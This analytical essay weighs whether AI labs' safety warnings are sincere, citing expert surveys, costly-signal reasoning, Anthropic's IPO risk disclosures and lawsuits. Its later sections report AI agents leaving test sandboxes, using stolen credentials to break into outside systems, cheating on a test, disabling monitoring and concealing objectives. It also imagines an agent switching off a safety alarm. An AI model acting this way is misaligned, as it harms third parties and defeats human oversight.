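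The labs' policy requests would be a better test of Sacks's argument. Amodei and Sam Altman have said that the most powerful models need regulation and independent testing before release. If such rules apply only to the most capable models, they fall mainly on the companies requesting them. If they apply to every developer, or if the labs get to choose the testers, his argument is much stronger.

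### Are independent experts as worried?

Alexander thinks all three accusations are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies mainly on a 2024 survey for the views of outside experts. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led the survey. By his account, over half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of most of its power, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the sample size and the participants' record of publishing at top AI venues.

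The previous round of the survey makes the 10% figure believable, but the result varies with the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers several versions of it for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Alexander's "over half" is therefore at the high end of what the same team found a year earlier.

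Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey in 2023, but declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Sceptics like him may be more likely to decline, which could bias the results. Grace's team checked for this kind of bias, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

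O'Donovan and colleagues share Dietterich's doubts about the framing. Their 3% figure is compatible with Alexander's claim because they asked a different question. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Their survey also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, a view that someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster could still hold. But their own survey received only 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. The results may not reflect the views of the other 96%, especially if people without strong views on AI's future mostly ignored the invitation.

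Later evidence tends to support Alexander. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late-2025 Delphi study (a survey of experts in several rounds) with 272 participants. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Financial losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the threshold was far below extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.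 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, supported that survey.

Alexander also points to individuals. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who quit a job at Google in 2023, as Alexander himself says a few lines earlier. Hinton is better evidence as someone who left a company in order to speak. Yann LeCun, the third winner, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

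Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If half the surveyed researchers say 10% or more, he is more worried than the typical one but hardly an outlier. The researchers' concern is strong evidence against the idea that marketing departments invented the danger. It is much weaker evidence against Shoker, whose complaint is about which dangers get attention, or against the capture charge, since a firm can exploit a fear that thousands of independent people share.

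### What the leaders said before they had companies

The earliest document Alexander cites is a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013 between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger from superintelligence. Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry at the time. A scientist had no obvious commercial reason to spend a day on this in 2013, so the conversation is good evidence that his interest was real. It doesn't show how likely he thought disaster was, or that he already held his current views.

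In July 2017 Amodei said on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, "I mainly work on safety." He said his team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which organisations would neglect safety, and hoped that AI developers could be made to cooperate as more of them joined in. He says much the same today, which shows that he is consistent. It doesn't show that he had nothing to gain, because he already worked at OpenAI. OpenAI was still a non-profit, which makes a financial motive less likely, though non-profits also compete for donors and researchers.

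Alexander also quotes a less flattering story from the New Yorker about the same period. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avert a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a colleague, but it illustrates how a lab's founders can include both people who fear the technology and people who mainly want to beat the competition. Both may sign the same public statement. Alexander's evidence shows that Amodei didn't make up his fears for Anthropic's benefit, but it doesn't show that everyone who speaks for a lab is sincere.

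### Would such a plot be foolish?

Events in 2026 lend some support to the charge of foolishness. Labs sought protective rules from an administration that had largely resisted binding regulation. One company had to reassure buyers about a product it had called dangerous. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose existential risks, a warning unlikely to raise its share price.

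A lab could still have tried this plan even if it was foolish, and the plan may look worse in hindsight than it did at the start. Before the 2024 election, a lab could reasonably have expected more sympathy for regulation. A patient lab might also care more about the next Congress than about the current White House, and the Associated Press story connected the warnings to political goals before the midterm elections.

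The strength of the reply also depends on the accusation. Trying to frighten people into buying software seems foolish. Steering a conversation towards future dangers and away from present ones takes little effort, and it could benefit a lab even if it worked only half the time. Regulatory capture falls in between, because strict rules burden the lab too, and it has to hope that they burden its rivals more.

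### Sincere people still choose when and how to speak

Even if Alexander is right that the leaders believe what they say, they still decide when to say it. They can publish an essay before or after a share listing, and on the day a critic resigns or a month later. They also choose the tone, and Coxon says they choose a milder one for the press. They choose which danger to describe and which remedy to propose. De and colleagues found that the companies call for regulation selectively, though selective calls can still be sincere.

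Safety rhetoric can serve a lab's reputation without anyone planning to deceive the public. For example, a communications team might draft five true statements and publish only the two that poll best. Over a few years, this kind of selection could produce much of the pattern that critics attribute to a plot, and it wouldn't show up in Alexander's evidence about beliefs.

Sincerity doesn't settle what a lab should do, either. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (Vitalik, 2026) assumes that many people at the labs believe in the danger, and is alarmed for that reason. Alexander has defended keeping open a plan in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin concludes that this plan is functionally "basically the exact same thing" as a blunter plan for American dominance.

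### What a costly signal is

If people can't judge a lab's sincerity by its words, they might be able to judge it by its sacrifices. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because it would be too great a sacrifice for an insincere actor. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Employers could treat a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get.

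Take two imaginary labs. One really fears its technology and the other only pretends to. Both gain the same amount of reputation from looking careful, but the sincere lab also values doing what it thinks is right. In millions of dollars:

| Act | Cost | Reputation gained | Value of conscience to the sincere lab | Net for the sincere lab | Net for the insincere lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a public warning | 10 | 40 | 50 | +80 | +30 |
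| Refuse a contract | 200 | 120 | 150 | +70 | −80 |
| Refuse it when the public is more impressed | 200 | 250 | 150 | +200 | +50 |

Both labs benefit from issuing the warning, so both issue it, and an observer can't use it to tell which lab is sincere. Refusing the contract in the second row does identify the sincere lab, because only that lab gains by refusing it.

Real labs are less predictable than this, but the same reasoning works with probabilities. An observer should multiply the odds that a lab is sincere by

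$$\frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{insincere})}.$$

A reader might start by giving a lab a 50% chance of being sincere. If 95% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would issue a warning, the ratio is 1.06, and hearing the warning raises that chance to 51%. If 60% of sincere labs but only 10% of insincere ones would refuse the contract, the ratio is 6, and a refusal raises the chance to 86%. Warnings from frontier labs, however eloquent, should therefore barely change anyone's mind about the labs' sincerity, though the warnings may still be true and worth acting on.

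In the last row of the table, the public is impressed enough to make the refusal profitable, so the insincere lab refuses too, and refusing no longer distinguishes a sincere lab from an insincere one. This is a drawback of Amodei's "Race to the Top". If customers and recruits reward responsible conduct, more labs should behave responsibly, as intended, but it will also be harder to tell which are sincere.

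Individuals can send costly signals too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him about $2 million in equity. Someone who was only pretending to worry would probably have signed. His refusal is good evidence that his concern was sincere and some evidence of the mood among OpenAI's staff, but it is little evidence about the company, because the equity at risk was his.

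### The price of the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost something in its dispute with the Pentagon by holding to a limit on how its models could be used. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

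In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the government had violated the company's First Amendment rights (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By 26 October, when its prospectus appeared, Anthropic had asked the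 full appeals court to rehear the case.

The majority's reasoning shows that a reputation for principle can count against a lab. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform national security functions. The Pentagon would have had less reason to fear this from a company with no public limits on how the military may use its models.

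Anthropic's refusal risked a $200 million contract and its other federal business. Its prospectus warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. But harm to a company is evidence of its motives only if the company expected it. Anthropic presumably knew it might lose the contract, but it may not have foreseen a designation that one court has since called illegal. The damage from the designation is therefore weaker evidence of why Anthropic first refused than of its motives in the months afterwards, when the consequences were clear and it could still have tried to settle by giving way.

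Refusing to help with mass surveillance probably also pleased many of Anthropic's employees and some of its customers, and a company that expected its researchers to quit if it agreed might have refused for purely commercial reasons. Nobody outside the company can reliably estimate these benefits. Still, an insincere lab would probably have been less likely to confront its own government over two contract terms, so the episode should raise an observer's estimate of Anthropic's sincerity more than any speech could.

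But it is mainly evidence that Anthropic's objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons are sincere. A company could hold both objections firmly and still think talk of extinction was nonsense. A sacrifice would be evidence of concern about catastrophe only if the company made it for that reason, for example by delaying a more powerful model while rivals carried on.

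## How safety statements can protect a lab in law

A warning can help a company in court because, in several areas of law, courts consider whether the company told people about a danger before it hurt them. This section covers the law of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Federal law governs the sale of shares, but injury law varies somewhat from state to state.

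### What a company must tell buyers of its shares

Before a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of that statement is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors. SEC rules require the prospectus to warn them of material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would think important. Lawyers call these warnings risk factors.

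Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Once they prove the error or omission, the company has very few defences, though its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

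Damages for a misleading registration statement are roughly the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth when the lawsuit began. Anthropic's offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). If a court found its registration statement misleading and the shares were worth $50 when the buyers sued, damages could reach $33 a share, or about $32 billion if every share qualified. Anthropic could reduce this by showing that something else had caused part of the fall in the share price.

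A risk is much harder to sue over once the company has disclosed it, because a buyer can hardly complain that the company left out a danger described in the prospectus. The company also has a complete defence against any buyer if it can prove that the buyer knew the truth at the time of purchase. The court judges the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so a company can correct its drafts until then. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, carries the usual notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". A second amendment followed on 10 November.

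### Warnings attached to forecasts

The "bespeaks caution" doctrine gives forecasts extra protection. If a company accompanies a prediction with specific warnings about what could go wrong, a court may decide that no reasonable investor would have relied on the prediction alone.

The best-known case concerned bonds that paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus said that the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It also warned that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and faced strong competition. The casino failed and bondholders sued, but in 1993 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against them because the warnings directly addressed the forecast. The judges added that a vague, all-purpose disclaimer would not have been enough. The doctrine covers only statements about the future, so it doesn't protect a false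 statement about the present.

Congress created a similar protection in 1995, the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of public reporting, so investors have little to check its forecasts against.

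Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the share sale as an initial public offering, which the safe harbour does not cover. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the older doctrine that judges developed to protect the forecasts in that document. Now that it has listed, forecasts in its later reports can qualify for the safe harbour if their warnings are good enough.

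### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its 26 October filing to risk, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section was also the longest of those compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), at 69,800 words. The next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400, and Meta's had 15,600. But long lists are normal, as Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Much of Anthropic's list also concerns ordinary risks such as debt, key staff and the supply of computing power.

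The contents of the risk section are more unusual than its length. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length the sentence on catastrophe, which opens with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic is reporting that people, some of them its own employees, worry that advanced AI could end humanity under certain conditions, but it doesn't quite say that its own models could.

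Anthropic is more direct elsewhere. It writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already bypassed its safeguards. On misalignment, it warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan picked out a warning that misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's safety research because they increasingly carry it out themselves. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

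Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, still thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as a prosaic problem. In his reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The sentence on catastrophe supports him, and it seems even milder beside Dario Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The passages on weapons and safeguards fit his reading less well, because in them Anthropic describes its own products and what has already happened.

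The filing is mild partly because risk factors exist to tell investors how they could lose money. Before it appeared, The State of AI, a website, predicted that Anthropic would present the danger of extinction as regulatory exposure, damage to its reputation and legal liability. This was largely right, though the filing did include the sentence about existential risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that even harms such as job losses and rogue agents appear only as risks to Anthropic. He wants companies to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. This is a reasonable proposal for new law, but securities law is mainly meant to protect people who buy securities.

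Understating a danger also gives the company less protection. After a disaster, Anthropic's lawyers would rather point to a blunt warning about its own models than to a report of other people's concerns. A company that cared only about winning shareholder lawsuits would have written a more frightening prospectus than the one Mowshowitz describes.

### When "may" is misleading

A risk factor can itself mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared this to warning a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead when the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

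The leading recent example is Facebook, which warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 the federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed this part of their case to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegation was true. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling and heard arguments in November 2024, but dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the ruling was correct.

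Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reasoned that risk factors are warnings about the future and that investors are unlikely to read them as statements about the present. A company can choose its wording, so it would be unwise to rely on this reasoning.

Anthropic had this problem because it was warning that models might act harmfully on their own after some of them had arguably done so. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, describes the incidents the company disclosed. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, someone mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password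 and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one individual's personal data.

If Anthropic had left out the incidents and written only that models "could" take harmful actions, investors would have had a strong argument that the warning was misleading. It included them and said it had found no evidence of models coordinating with one another or trying to evade oversight.

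The second amendment made the incidents more prominent. 梁 (2026) compared the two November versions for the Chinese outlet Huxiu in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, and found that Anthropic had moved the risk of misaligned models to the top of the list and now described what had happened rather than what might happen. 梁 treats the incidents as new to the filing, but Mills had already reported them on 26 October. The more prominent placement probably still helps Anthropic by making it harder to argue that the company buried the facts among 93 pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the first amendment had updated another warning, adding that AI might soon dramatically speed up the company's own research.

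### Warnings to people who use a product

Product liability law covers injuries from defective products. A product can be defective because the maker built one copy badly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because it came without an adequate warning. In a failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known about a danger and did not adequately warn of it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

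An adequate warning can therefore defeat the claim. But it has to reach the person using the product and explain what the danger is, how serious it is and how to avoid it. For example, "Do not stand on the top step" is a much more useful warning than "This ladder can be dangerous".

In Texas and many other states, a manufacturer can't use even an excellent warning as a substitute for a reasonable design change. In a 1998 Texas case, a mechanic, Roberto Martinez, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a rim half an inch too large. The tyre exploded and injured him badly. It carried a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld his claim against the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, because there was evidence that a safer design was available and that competitors were already using it.

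A warning gives even less protection against claims by bystanders, who never saw it and never chose to take the risk. California's highest court held in 1969 that people hurt by a defective car could sue the manufacturer even if they had not bought or used the car. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they are getting. But a good warning to the user may still defeat a bystander's claim if the only complaint is that the maker should have warned the user.

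Nobody yet knows how far these rules apply to AI models. According to Almazora, Anthropic says in its filing that it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, and that it is still unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. If a court treats a model as a service, product liability usually doesn't apply and the plaintiff has to prove negligence. Agents add a further difficulty because they can harm someone other than the person they act for, and a contract that limits a customer's claims generally can't limit the claims of someone who never signed it. Anthropic also told investors that it was uncertain how well its contracts would protect it when an agent causes harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

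### Published safety practice and reasonable care

Negligence law asks whether the company took reasonable care. The judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for this in 1947. Let $B$ be the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L.$$

Juries don't usually calculate this, and for a new technology nobody knows $P$ with any confidence. So courts also look at what other companies in the industry do, and safety publications can help a lab show this. Suppose several labs publish safety frameworks, which set out their rules for testing models and holding back dangerous ones, and the frameworks all call for similar tests. A lab that ran those tests can tell a jury that it did what careful companies do. The labs have then helped set the standard the jury holds them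 to. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks, so a jury is likely to have several to compare.

A lab can follow industry custom and still be negligent, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into port. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every frontier lab skipped an affordable test that would have prevented an accident, a court could find all of them negligent.

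A published safety framework is evidence of care only if the lab follows it. If the lab ignores it, having published it probably makes the lab's legal position worse.

### Vague assurances

Courts often excuse a company's vague praise of itself as puffery, on the theory that no reasonable person relies on it. A restaurant that advertises the best coffee in the world doesn't have to prove it. The same reasoning protects many corporate statements about values. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a shareholder claim over the health insurer Cigna's statements about integrity and compliance because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

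Specific assurances are riskier than vague ones. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, and investors alleged that the company had misled them about safety, partly by citing accident rates better than the industry average. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case. Massey had talked about safety repeatedly and used figures, so the judge did not accept that its statements were all puffery.

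"We care deeply about safety" would very probably count as puffery, while "we tested this model for help with bioweapons before release" would not, because it is either true or false. Amodei's statement to the UN Security Council that Anthropic has "the best track record in the industry" is harder to classify. "Best" is typical of puffery, but people can compare track records, as they can accident rates at coal mines.

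These rules give a lab an incentive to make its warnings specific and its reassurances vague. The public would benefit more from reassurances it could check.

### One sentence in three lawsuits

Suppose a lab warns in its prospectus that "our models may cause catastrophic harm" and sells shares at $80. The owner of a small chemical plant uses the lab's agent to run the plant more efficiently. The agent treats a safety alarm as an obstacle and switches it off. A fire injures the owner and kills a neighbour, and the lab's shares fall to $50. The investors, the owner and the neighbour's family sue the lab.

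The sentence helps the lab most against the investors, who can't easily claim that the lab hid the possibility of a disaster. But the sentence would fit almost any disaster, so a court might treat it as boilerplate, especially if the investors complain about a forecast that the agents would soon run factories safely. If the lab's agents had already switched off alarms during tests, the word "may" could be misleading. And if the prospectus also said that the agents could not override safety equipment, that was a false statement of fact, which a general warning would not correct.

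The sentence gives the lab almost no protection against the plant owner, because people who buy software don't read the vendor's prospectus. Even if it appeared on the login screen, it would not tell the owner what might go wrong or how to prevent it. A better warning would be: "In tests, this agent has switched off alarms. Do not connect it to safety equipment." If the owner read this and connected the agent anyway, a failure-to-warn claim would probably fail. The owner could still argue that the agent's design was defective if the lab could, at reasonable cost, have blocked it from changing safety equipment. The neighbour's family could make the same argument, and the warning would not bind them.

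The sentence gives the lab little help in negligence, because it isn't a precaution. Suppose a block on changes to safety equipment would have cost $2 million, and without it there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidents costing $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million, so by Hand's formula the lab should have paid for the block. A line in the prospectus doesn't change that calculation. The specific warning might, because some customers would obey it. If it cut the chance of an accident by three quarters, the expected loss would fall to $1.25 million, and leaving out the block might be reasonable. The lab would also want to show that it had followed a published testing procedure at least as strict as its rivals'.

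So the same six words offer partial protection against investors, hardly any against a customer, and none against the neighbour's design claim. This assumes that courts stay open and the lab stays solvent after the disaster. Anthropic says insurers might be unable to cover much larger harms. Victims of those harms might win in court and still collect only a fraction of their losses, whatever the lab had said beforehand.

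### Legal effect and motive

Anthropic's risk factors probably protect it against some lawsuits, but this doesn't show that it wrote them for that reason. The SEC requires companies to disclose material risks, so a lab that feared its technology would have had to write much the same thing as a lab that only pretended to. By the reasoning about costly signals, the disclosure should barely change anyone's estimate of Anthropic's sincerity.

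The warnings also didn't visibly cost the company much. It had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, but it priced them at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors bought the shares even though they could have read that the technology might threaten humanity, but we can't tell whether the price would have been higher without the warnings.

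The speeches and essays that critics usually have in mind when they complain about safety rhetoric give a lab little legal protection. A speech at the UN doesn't work as a product warning, because few users of Claude will have heard it, and it isn't a precaution either. Such speeches may also create legal risk, and Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The charge that labs talk about safety to protect themselves legally is therefore much stronger for prospectuses and product warnings than for public alarm about superintelligence.

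Proving that a lab issued a warning for legal protection would take evidence of how people inside it made the decision, such as a message asking for stronger wording because of a threatened lawsuit, even though nobody's view of the risk had changed. The length of a filing's risk section is weaker evidence. Reuters found that this section was longer in Anthropic's public filing than in a confidential draft, as Almazora notes. Lawyers may have added the extra pages to protect the company legally, but the SEC's staff also comment on drafts, and Anthropic may have had more incidents to report.

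## How safety statements are used against the labs in court

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk might be used against it in litigation. Soon afterward, on 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic and four other companies, and quoted a prospectus that Anthropic had amended two days earlier.

Plaintiffs have used every kind of safety rhetoric against the labs. "Pending" in this table means no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

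| Suit | Filed | How the plaintiffs use the labs' words | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | 2024 | Founding commitments as binding | Musk lost in May 2026 because he sued too late, and said he would appeal |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June 2026 | Marketing of ChatGPT as concealment of its risks | Pending |
| Chatbot subscribers v. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI | 18 September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown as collusion | Pending |
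| Eight states v. OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Assurances about ChatGPT as deceptive | Pending |
| Nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | 12 November 2026 | Warnings as proof of knowledge | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Assurances about testing as deceptive | Pending |

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. The models left the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they reached the company's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

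The agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test. In a statement quoted by City & State PA (2026), OpenAI said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or applications. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

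California alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, reports that the attack involved about 17,600 separate actions and that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board.

Officials soon treated the attack as a consumer-protection matter. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition included 15 states. In September a public-interest law nonprofit sued, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

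OpenAI itself has disclosed the basic facts of the attack. The argument is about what it knew and what it had told people beforehand.

### The assurances California calls misleading

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He says it also promised robust monitoring of its models and sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He calls these statements misleading to customers and the public.

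Bonta alleges that during testing OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public products. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Headwaters Wire reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

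Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, people who relied on OpenAI's public reports would not have known about at least two-thirds of the incidents.

The main legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is unusually broad here, because the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them or that anyone relied on it. This standard is close to the first definition of safetywashing, if that definition is read as describing an effect rather than an aim.

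A company might argue that the First Amendment protects its safety statements as part of public debate. Nike made this argument after a San Francisco activist, Marc Kasky, sued over press releases and letters in which it denied mistreating factory workers. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding it, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. By the California court's reasoning, it is much easier to sue a lab over a description of its own sandboxes than over an essay about whether superintelligence might kill everyone.

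Bonta mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances in the introduction to his complaint, but a court will want the exact words. "Strict control" could turn out to be puffery. "Constant oversight" is a better target because whether anyone was watching is a question of fact. OpenAI could also argue that its customers didn't care about the assurances. A person who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails has probably never read about how the company tests unreleased models. That argument would be a serious obstacle to customer refunds but a smaller one to civil penalties.

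Bonta's other theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. His best precedent is probably the lead paint litigation, in which a California appeals court held in 2017 that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The court required proof that the companies knew of the danger at the time. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would help him prove that it knew of the risk. He can also use its assurances to show that it misled people about that risk. Courts in other states have been less willing to extend nuisance law, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment based on it.

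Boone reported that Bonta's complaint also cites a later disclosure, from October, in which OpenAI said its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove fault, so as not to discourage repairs, but they give much less protection to a company's own description of what went wrong.

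### What the state could win, and OpenAI's answer

Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation, and courts have some freedom in deciding that. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total for both defendants would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2022 after an appeals court accepted penalties for about 240,000 misleading communications.

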